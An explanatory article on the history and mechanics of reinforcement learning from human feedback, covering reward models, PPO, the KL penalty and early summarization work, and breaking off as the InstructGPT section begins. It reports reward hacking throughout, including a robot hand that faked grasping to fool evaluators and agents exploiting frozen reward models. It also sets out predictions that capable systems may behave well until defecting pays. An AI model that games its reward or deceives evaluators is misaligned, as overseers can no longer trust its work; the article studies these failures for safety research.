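# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: predicted and actual difficulty, from 2017 to production assistants

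## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what did the 2017 experiments do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. People compare two or more examples of that behavior and pick the better one. A separate network learns to predict their picks, and the system then learns to get high scores from that network. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method could teach a system to play Atari games and move simulated robots with a few hours of human labor. OpenAI later applied it to language models, most visibly in InstructGPT (2022), and it became a standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

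The people who developed RLHF wrote down their concerns about it as they worked, so those concerns can be compared with what later went wrong and what went better than expected. Understanding them takes some knowledge of how the parts of RLHF fit together, since each part can fail in its own way.

### Acting, comparing, fitting

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The system being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible action. For an Atari agent, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is usually the game score. Training raises the probability of moves that tend to lead to more reward.

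Most goals don't come with a score that an agent can maximize. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to write either goal as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behavior that satisfies the formula but isn't what people want. A person can recognize a scrambled egg, but an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to grade all of it would be too expensive. The team therefore had people judge less than 1% of the behavior and trained a reward model to grade the rest. A reward model is a network that takes in behavior and outputs a score, fitted so that the scores predict which of two behaviors people would prefer.

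Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. Software picks pairs of short clips from that behavior and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on all the answers it has so far, and its updated scores go back to the first process.

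Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, then asked about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most.

### From picks to scores

A comparison shows which clip won, while the policy needs a number. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the reward model's scores for two clips, each summed over the steps of the clip. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

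$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

The chance that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0, the chance is 50%. With a gap of 1, the person has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring clip, and with a gap of 3, a 95% chance. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning.

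Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights to make the observed answers as unsurprising as possible. The quantity to minimize is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the person picked clip 1, then $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$; a tie puts one half on each; "can't tell" answers drop out. Suppose clip 1 leads by 1 point. If the person picks it, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks the other clip the loss is 1.31, and training pulls the two scores closer together.

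People also click the wrong button. Under the bare formula, an error is almost impossible when the gap is large (about one in 22,000 at a gap of 10), so a single careless answer could badly distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. With a gap of 1, the predicted chance of picking the higher-scoring option becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%, and it stays below 95% however large the gap.

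This is a crude model of human error because it assumes one error rate for every person and every pair of clips. It does not cover somebody who misreads the same kind of clip every time. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) retested the 2017 approach and a stronger successor on simulated teachers with various flaws, and found that even random errors matter. Both methods often did poorly when the teachers gave wrong answers, including with a teacher that erred one time in ten. Label smoothing, a close relative of the 10% correction, did not help in these tests.

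### What the 2017 experiments found

The team tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. To keep the reward hidden, they blacked out the on-screen score and stopped telling the agent when an episode ended, since a game that ends when the player dies would reveal that dying is bad.

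Contractors did most of the judging. They read a short description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip "in which better things happen". For Atari, they also played the game for five minutes before judging. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For comparison, the team also ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and its own method with synthetic labels, which a program generated from the true reward.

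On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On the task with a walking robot called Ant, human answers did clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, which is a useful step towards walking.

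Atari was harder. With 5,500 human comparisons the agents learned substantially on most of the games, usually a little worse than with the same number of synthetic labels. Two games stand out:

- In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback beat training on the true reward. The score depends on passing other cars, which an agent rarely manages by random exploration. People rewarded any progress toward passing, and so gave the agent a trail to follow. (The result was about level with DQN, a different algorithm trained on the true score, so the win was over one way of using the score.)
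- In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement, reports that the method achieved superhuman results on Enduro but "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout.

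Neither game is strong evidence on its own, because every human-feedback result in the paper comes from a single training run, and deep reinforcement learning results vary a lot between identically configured runs. The other curves average three runs on Atari and five on the robot tasks. The overall pattern across the fifteen tasks is more reliable than the result on any one of them.

The more important experiments involved goals with no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to make. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot meanwhile went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a clumsier flip. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from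 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300, even though this is nearly the opposite of what the game rewards. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success by eye, so these results show that the method can work when evaluators are well informed and know exactly what they want.

Christiano and colleagues also compared the cost of labels with the cost of compute. An Atari run used about $25 of compute. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on labels would soon bring diminishing returns, because labels already cost about as much as compute.

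That sum doesn't include the labor of getting the system to work. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes a spare-time reproduction that took eight months instead of the planned three and cost about $850 in computing. One bug, in how the code rescaled rewards and pixel values, took a couple of months to find, partly because the reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout. Settings that had worked on a toy task succeeded in only one of three reruns. The reproduction eventually succeeded, and its code, published as *learning from human preferences*, trained a Pong agent on synthetic labels and an Enduro agent on human ones.

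### The endless rally and the robot hand

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Each comparison provided much more information when it used clips instead of single frames. On the robot tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to numerical scores, though on Atari neither was consistently better. Asking about clips on which the reward models disagreed was less successful, and on some tasks it did worse than picking clips at random.

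In the most informative test, the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, and the policy then trained against it with no further feedback. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and that played extremely long volleys repeating the same sequence of shots.

Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking (scoring well on the reward signal in ways its designers did not want) and explained how it happens. Early clips show an agent that plays badly. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no clip covered, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Some of its predictions are too high, and a policy that maximizes predicted reward drifts toward those situations. The team ran these tests with synthetic labels, so human error did not cause the problem. Every label was correct, but none covered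 the kind of play the policy ended up in. Fresh comparisons fix this because the evaluator sees clips of the pointless rally and prefers clips where the agent wins a point, which lowers the predicted reward for rallying. Christiano and colleagues concluded more generally that human feedback has to continue alongside training.

The other 2017 failure occurred in a task where a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI reported that the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators saw a flat image and approved. The reward model could accurately predict evaluators' choices and still be wrong about grasping, and more comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene as depth cues so evaluators could see where the hand was.

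That repair worked because the researchers already knew the grasp was fake and could see why the evaluators were missing it. OpenAI's post describes the episode in a few sentences and gives no count, so it shows that this can happen but provides little evidence of how common it was.

### What changes for language models

A language model is already a policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by drawing tokens one after another. A base model, trained only to predict text, starts with far more ability than a new Atari agent, which acts at random, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT in three stages, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*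 (2026) still presents the same three as typical.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Labelers, the people paid to produce training data, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the base model learns to imitate those answers. This gives the policy a sensible starting point. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Next comes the reward model. Labelers rank several answers to the same prompt, between four and nine in InstructGPT's case, so that a single ranking yields from 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The formula is the one from 2017 without the allowance for random answers. For each pair, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, the loss is

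$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The last stage uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to increase that score. The policy receives a prompt and writes a whole answer, and the episode ends with one score for that answer. In effect, the answer is a single action. The algorithm treats each token as a step, but the reward model scores only the finished text, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. As it writes, the policy sees nothing new except its own words, which makes this setting much simpler than a game of Pong.

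These systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues published it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the month after the human-preferences paper, whose experiments used two older algorithms, A2C and TRPO. PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it samples some actions, estimates how much better or worse each one did than expected, and shifts the policy's probabilities accordingly. Such methods can shift the policy too far based on one batch of samples. PPO takes the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and its training objective gives no further credit for moving that ratio beyond a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a 10% chance before the update, raising it above 12% does not improve the objective until new samples are drawn. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that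 a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

### The objective and the KL penalty

The full quantity that Ouyang and colleagues maximized is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

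Here $\pi$ is the policy, $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The reward model's score, $r(x,y)$, pushes the policy toward answers that labelers would probably prefer. The last term, with weight $\gamma$, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. Ouyang and colleagues added it because training on preferences alone had reduced the model's ability on standard language tests. Many versions of RLHF leave this term out.

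The middle term is the KL penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, a measure of how far apart their probabilities are. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used $\beta = 0.1$ for summarizing news articles. At that value, if the policy has become 100 times as likely as the reference model to give some answer, that answer loses 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points of reward.

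The KL penalty measures the policy's total distance from its starting point, whereas PPO's limit on updates compares the policy with its previous version, so many small steps can still move it a long way. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) treats the two as penalties of the same kind with different reference points.

Ziegler and colleagues explained that the penalty for moving away from the original language model keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. They had found that collecting fresh comparisons throughout training was cumbersome and made label quality hard to control, so they recommended collecting them in large batches. With batches, the reward model stays fixed for long stretches while the policy changes, which is the condition that produced the endless rallies in Pong. The penalty partly makes up for the missing feedback.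 When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to write cheerful text, using an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human judges, the output included strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

There is another reason, which would apply even if the reward model were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that a policy which maximizes reward alone should put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and so lose the variety of the original model. With the penalty, the best possible policy has an exact form:

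$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the ideal result is the reference model with its answers reweighted by their scores. Take two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, one of which scores a point higher. With $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy gives the better answer 2.7 times as often. With $\beta = 0.1$ it does so about 22,000 times as often, so a weak penalty hands nearly all control to the reward model. And an answer to which the reference model gives no probability at all stays at zero, whatever its score. Real training only approximates this optimum.

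Practice has since changed in some respects. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) notes that PPO is now used alongside algorithms such as GRPO and RLOO. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, direct preference methods rearrange the formula for the ideal policy so that they can train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The KL penalty is no longer universal either. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that did without one, but these runs trained models to reason, and at least one run used rule-based rewards, so they are weak evidence that a learned model of human preferences is safe to maximize without the penalty. The same paper notes that the penalty limits how far the policy can move on a faulty reward but does not correct the reward.

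## What did researchers of the time expect to be hard?

Researchers worried about faulty rewards well before anyone put RLHF into a product, and between 2015 and 2019 several published predictions of what would go wrong. Most of these predictions are hedged and few contain numbers, so testing one requires first deciding what result would have contradicted it.

The authors were also a small, overlapping group. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped write both a 2016 list of safety problems and the 2017 human-preferences paper. Jan Leike, who also helped write the 2017 paper, worked on two of the main documents from 2018. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what the wider field believed.

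### The cost of asking people

Christiano explained the cost problem in a 2015 blog post, *Efficient feedback*. Suppose a team wants a system that answers questions. If people write example answers, the team can store them and train any number of systems on them. Ratings of a system's own answers mostly apply to that one system, and they become outdated as its answers change. Christiano called this expense "a particularly hard constraint" on research into controlling AI, and thought it might remain an obstacle in the long term.

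Christiano proposed a fix close to RLHF, in which an evaluator learns to predict people's ratings of the answers. He saw an advantage in comparisons over scores, because the standard can rise as the system improves without anyone recalibrating a scale. The idea was simple, but he suspected that making it work well would be "both challenging and informative".

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues called the same difficulty scalable oversight. In their example, a robot that cleans an office should ideally be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in. Among other approaches, they suggested training a model to predict the missing rewards. They thought this might be "eminently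 feasible", since many reinforcement learning algorithms already fitted something similar.

The 2017 experiments made human feedback practical for games and simulated robots. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, published that June, noted that tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails would take more feedback and could be expensive. Amodei told the outlet that richer feedback might help, such as language or pointing to the part of the screen that shows good behavior.

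In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published in late 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues listed five challenges for the approach, beginning with whether a realistic budget could buy enough feedback. They thought this problem might get easier with agents that had already learned a broad range of real-world tasks. Such agents might have picked up concepts like fairness and cooperation, so people would only need to point to those concepts instead of teaching them from scratch. But an agent that generalizes differently from people might still solve tasks in bizarre ways, however many labels it had.

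The worry about cost would be correct if teams could not afford enough labels to train something useful on open-ended tasks. A high price per label would not be enough to show this, because a few thousand labels might be sufficient. The guess about capable agents needs a separate test of whether stronger starting models need fewer labels for the same task.

### Reward hacking

A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can get full marks by closing its eyes. This is one of several examples of reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues gave in 2016, and two of the causes they described apply directly to a reward model trained on human judgments:

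- A neural network that scores a huge range of possible behavior may give absurdly high scores to some of it.
- A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimizes it hard. Economists know this as Goodhart's law. A robot's use of bleach might normally go along with how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain.

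"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. It also allowed that the problem might not occur in the simple systems of the time, or that developers could correct it as they went along without too much harm. Individual cases therefore can't easily refute the prediction, because it is consistent with both hacks that engineers patch and hacks they miss. The predicted trend is easier to test, since it would be wrong if more capable policies, working on more complex tasks, exploited their rewards no more than simple ones do.

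Leike and colleagues divided the problem into reward gaming, where the reward model gives a high score to behavior that people don't want, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by altering the feedback or the code. They were unsure that tampering would matter in practice, since careful software design might prevent it. Gaming worried them more. A better reward model would solve it in principle, but they said that whether this works in practice was possibly the approach's greatest weakness.

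In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games, first on recorded expert play and then with the 2017 method. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, which would take about nine hours at their labeling rate, though most runs used synthetic labels. The agents beat pure imitation of the expert in seven games.

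To test for reward hacking, the team froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game than an agent whose reward model was trained alongside it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

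This is a stronger result than the endless rallies in Pong, because the reward model had learned from an entire successful training run rather than only from early, clumsy play, and a new agent still found loopholes in it. As in the Pong test, the labels were synthetic, so human error wasn't the cause. Timing explains part of the problem. The reward models tracked the score less well over short stretches of play than over long ones, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment.

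With continuing feedback, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance, especially when labels were noisy, but no persistent hacking. They concluded that keeping a person in the loop prevents reward hacking in Atari. The evidence is limited, because the three games that failed were the ones the team had added for being hard to explore, and the published curves show the collapse in one run per game. Still, the experiment turns a general warning into a more specific prediction that hacking should persist where a reward model stays fixed while a policy trains hard against it, and should be correctable where fresh feedback keeps arriving.

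The few runs with human labelers had a different problem, in that people's attempts to be helpful did more damage than their mistakes. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were mistakes, which did little damage except in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, people also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not punish dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favored hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent was sometimes rewarded for dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

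### Three more challenges on the 2018 list

Besides the amount of feedback and reward hacking, Leike and colleagues listed three challenges:

- Feedback distribution. The reward model has to be accurate about behavior that no feedback has covered, which it was not in Pong. Otherwise it can neither draw the agent toward good options nor warn it off bad ones. Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution.
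- Unacceptable outcomes. In a simulator, the worst that can happen is a restart. In the real world there are emails that an assistant should never send and ingredients that a cooking robot should never use. The agent has to learn to avoid these without trying them, and has to go on avoiding them when someone crafts an input to trip it up.
- The reward-result gap. An agent may behave badly even with a correct reward, because it explored too little or its training stalled. The gap is the difference between the reward model and whatever reward the agent, judging by its behavior, seems to be pursuing.

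The reward-result gap is the hardest of these to check. In an Atari game, researchers can compare the reward model with the game's true score. There is no such score for essays, so when a language model writes a bad essay, it may be unclear whether the reward model or the training caused the problem.

Their main remedy was continuing feedback, which they expected to help with the amount of feedback, its distribution and reward hacking. They also wanted feedback on unacceptable outcomes before they happened, for example through descriptions in ordinary language, just as people learn about dangers from stories.

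### Can people judge the answers?

RLHF is most useful where judging is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues assumed this holds for many tasks, and supported the assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. They granted that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as working it out, but thought it would hold if the system also had to explain its answer. The analogy depends on the judge checking correctly, so it offers little reassurance about a judge who is tired, biased or lacks the necessary expertise.

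Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, did not expect human judges to give reliably correct answers, for four reasons. People have biases, and their quick answers reflect snap judgment more than careful thought. They also lack specialist knowledge. For example, whether an injury amounts to malpractice may depend on both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, are too large for anyone to work through. Finally, some answers are right only within a particular community.

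From this they predicted that advanced AI systems might, without any intent to deceive, give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways people don't notice. A system that learns from human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best. (Ajeya Cotra's warning about "sycophants" came later, in 2021.) Training that makes answers more convincing but not more accurate would support the prediction, while it would count against the prediction if approval and accuracy rose together, even on questions the judges could not answer themselves.

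Irving and Askell hoped that debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, would help. They suspected that debate would improve judges above some threshold of quality and amplify the biases of those below it, but they didn't claim to know which side people fall on. The models of 2019 couldn't argue in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters. In one informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, the layperson who sat in on the debate sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. One trial isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but it shows that an honest expert can lose even if the liar isn't especially clever.

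Researchers paid less attention to disagreement between people. Irving and Askell predicted that people and cultures would still disagree about what is good even after ideal reflection, but they wrote mainly about a single person's values because that problem was already hard enough. Leike and colleagues called the question of whose preferences to follow obviously important but left it out of scope. Neither paper included a prediction of what would happen when a company averaged many labelers' answers into one reward model.

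### Plans nobody can follow, and systems that wait

Christiano's main worry concerned systems far more powerful than any that existed. A post of March 2018 describes a hypothetical one. It searches ahead as the board-game program AlphaZero does, predicts what its sensors will show, and picks plans using a reward model fitted to people's ratings of those predictions. Christiano expected disaster even if the system pursued human approval faithfully. Once its plans become too complicated to follow, people can only judge whether the predicted results look good, and controlling what a camera shows is often easier than improving the world. (The robot hand of 2017 had managed a crude version of this.)

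Christiano considered asking people whether humans remained in control instead, but objected that people could at best tell whether humans seemed to be in control. Asking whether the outcome was good would require people to evaluate whole futures. In an interview the same year, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that no human understands. People can approve the design blindly, or they can refuse and permanently give up whatever such systems could do for them.

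The March 2018 post also raises the problem that many networks with different goals could earn high ratings on every training example. Further training rewards a better understanding of what people want, but a system with somewhat wrong goals can also use that understanding to appear helpful. Christiano expected training to produce some of this behavior. Such a system would behave well while that served its goals, then defect once defecting served them better. Alignment researchers call this a treacherous turn.

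Christiano predicted that a very powerful planner would behave well until defecting benefited it, so good behavior from an ordinary assistant is little evidence against his prediction. A fairer test would be to give a capable model a believable opportunity to defect, or to examine its internals for goals that don't show in its behavior. If a weak model passed such a test, we would still learn little about very powerful planners.

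Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thought Christiano was too optimistic about a more basic step. In a 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky objected that training for some behavior produces something that mostly conforms to it but with strange exceptions. That prediction is easier to test on modest systems, since models that follow their training on ordinary inputs and fail oddly on unusual ones would support it.

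### What Christiano remembered later

Christiano's later recollections complicate this picture. In 2023 Christiano recalled that, before 2017, most machine-learning researchers in conversation had dismissed training on costly human judgments for mundane practical reasons, and so took little interest in its deeper flaws. In another comment, comparing old posts with the world of 2023, Christiano reported having expected by 2017 that RLHF would work fairly well on language models, and said this expectation had shaped research choices and discussions inside OpenAI but had not come through clearly in public writing.

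Both recollections may be accurate, but they are weaker evidence than a dated prediction because people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. Christiano was also defending his research record, and acknowledged a likely bias in reading it. His account gains some credibility because he admits, in the comment on old posts, that he made a significant mistake about how much long training would matter.

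The written record partly supports the claim about cost. Documents from 2015 to 2018 repeatedly treat the cost of feedback as a serious obstacle. But the writers, who were enthusiasts, thought they could get around it, and some of them called a version of the solution feasible in 2016. The skeptics whom Christiano remembers left no statements in these documents, so we depend on his memory of conversations for how many there were and how firmly they held the view.

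The recollection of expecting success with language has less support. *Efficient feedback* uses question answering as its example, which shows an early interest in language, but it predicts difficulty. In June 2017 The Register listed writing and tech support among the tasks the method could be useful for, which is a statement of hope. The March 2018 post fits the recollection better, because its central worry arises only if a system gets good at earning human approval. However, it doesn't say when that would happen or that the system would be a language model.

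Research choices are also ambiguous evidence of what researchers expected. Christiano has said that a language-model prototype in mid-2017 performed too poorly to justify a larger version, and that the team continued anyway. That suggests confidence, but he has also said that the work was partly meant to get people working on the method's flaws, which the team could have wanted even if it didn't expect the method to work well.

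The table leaves out the recollections and lists only predictions that their authors published at the time.

| Prediction | Who and when | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback costs too much | Christiano, 2015; Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Teams can't afford enough labels for open-ended tasks | A modest label budget is enough |
| Broadly capable agents may need less feedback | Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Stronger starting models need fewer labels | They need as many or more |
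| Reward hacking grows with complexity | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | More capable policies exploit their rewards more | They exploit them no more than simple ones do |
| Reward models fail on unfamiliar behavior | Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Accuracy falls as the policy changes | Accuracy holds without new labels |
| Unacceptable outcomes are hard to rule out | Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Crafted inputs still produce forbidden behavior | Systems avoid it even under attack |
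| Good rewards can still give bad behavior | Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Policies miss goals that the reward model scores correctly | Failures trace back to the reward model |
| Judges will approve plausible wrong answers | Irving and Askell, 2019 | Approval rises without accuracy | Both rise together on hard questions |
| People will go on disagreeing | Irving and Askell, 2019 | Careful, informed judges still split | Time and information bring agreement |
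| People can't evaluate very complex plans | Christiano, 2018 | Bad plans win approval because their results look good | Judges, perhaps with AI help, catch them |
| Systems may behave well until they can defect | Christiano, 2018 | Capable models defect when given a believable chance | They don't, and inspection finds no hidden goals |

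## How did the method reach language models, and how well did InstructGPT work?

Christiano and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, first tried to use RLHF on a language model in mid-2017, and the prototype was disappointing. They built it on an LSTM network, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a limited memory of what came before. Christiano still planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018. By about the end of that year, he also hoped to have a prototype of amplification, a more ambitious scheme in which people tackle hard questions with help from AI systems. In 2023, he judged both schedules to have been about 2.5 times too optimistic.

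This delay seems to have had more ordinary causes than the problems with labels and faulty rewards predicted in publications of those years. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who was more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to test the method, started a larger team. The team had to build the software for fine-tuning large language models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2, and its first results came out in September 2019. Christiano doesn't mention a shortage of labels, though his account is brief and dates from years later.

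### A summarizer that learned to copy

For those first results, Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two of the four tasks were to continue a passage from a book, cheerfully in one task and with vivid description in the other. The remaining two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

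The style tasks went well. Training used 5,000 such choices, about as many labels as the 2017 team had used for a single Atari game. Labelers then preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. Labelers also preferred the cheerful model to one trained on an automatic classifier of product reviews, 77% to 23%. The tasks were easy, though, because each continuation was only about a sentence long and GPT-2 could already write fluently.

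The team used 60,000 labels for each kind of summary. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. But they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries. The model had learned to do something similar. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though it usually skipped openings such as "hi" or "hello".

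Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize made-up information and didn't mention copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The second explanation is that some labelers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy, and so rewarded it.

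This failure was milder than the one Irving and Askell had predicted that same year, in which judges approve answers that sound plausible but are wrong. Here approval and accuracy rose together. The researchers wanted real summarizing but didn't get it, and they had not clearly asked the labelers to reward it.

They also failed to notice the problem in time, partly because they collected labels throughout training and refitted the reward model 19 times during each run. They often learned only after training had ended that label quality had dropped. Yet collecting labels during training did seem to help with summaries. Labelers preferred the resulting model about 65% of the time over one trained only on labels of the original model's outputs. The researchers cautioned that separate runs varied a lot, and that they could rarely afford to repeat one with human labelers.

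During the project, a code reorganization introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward whatever labelers liked least. This would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and with both reversed, the output stayed close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting labelers halt a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord.

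The reward model must have captured the labelers' dislikes fairly accurately, since reversing its scores led to the content they rated lowest. The accident therefore shows that the method worked and that it would work just as well for a bad goal.

### Better summaries, at a price

Stiennon and colleagues set out to fix the labeling. They collected all their comparisons in large batches, as Ziegler's team had recommended, and worked much more closely with the labelers, giving them detailed instructions, training and regular feedback, answering their questions in a shared chat room, and repeatedly checking that they agreed with the researchers. They also trained on Reddit posts instead of news articles, because copying the first few sentences summarizes a news article well but a Reddit post poorly.

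With about 65,000 comparisons, the results were much better. Labelers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained 1.3-billion-parameter model over human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Feedback-trained models also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news. Too much training against the reward model eventually made summaries worse, so these figures depend on stopping training before that happens.

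There are several reasons to discount the result somewhat:

- The human-written summaries came from the Reddit users who had written the posts, so they were not a very high bar.
- The trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length takes about 5 percentage points off their lead, although the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time.
- The team could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human writing for the other models to imitate. Some of the gain may therefore come from better data and not from reinforcement learning.

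Labeling also took thousands of hours, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). That is a lot for a single task, so the old worry about the cost of feedback still looked reasonable in 2020.

### InstructGPT

According to Christiano's later account, the summarization work made the method look ready for products, and some of the team, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, began applying it to them. This led to InstructGPT, which had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers asked for rather than a single task.

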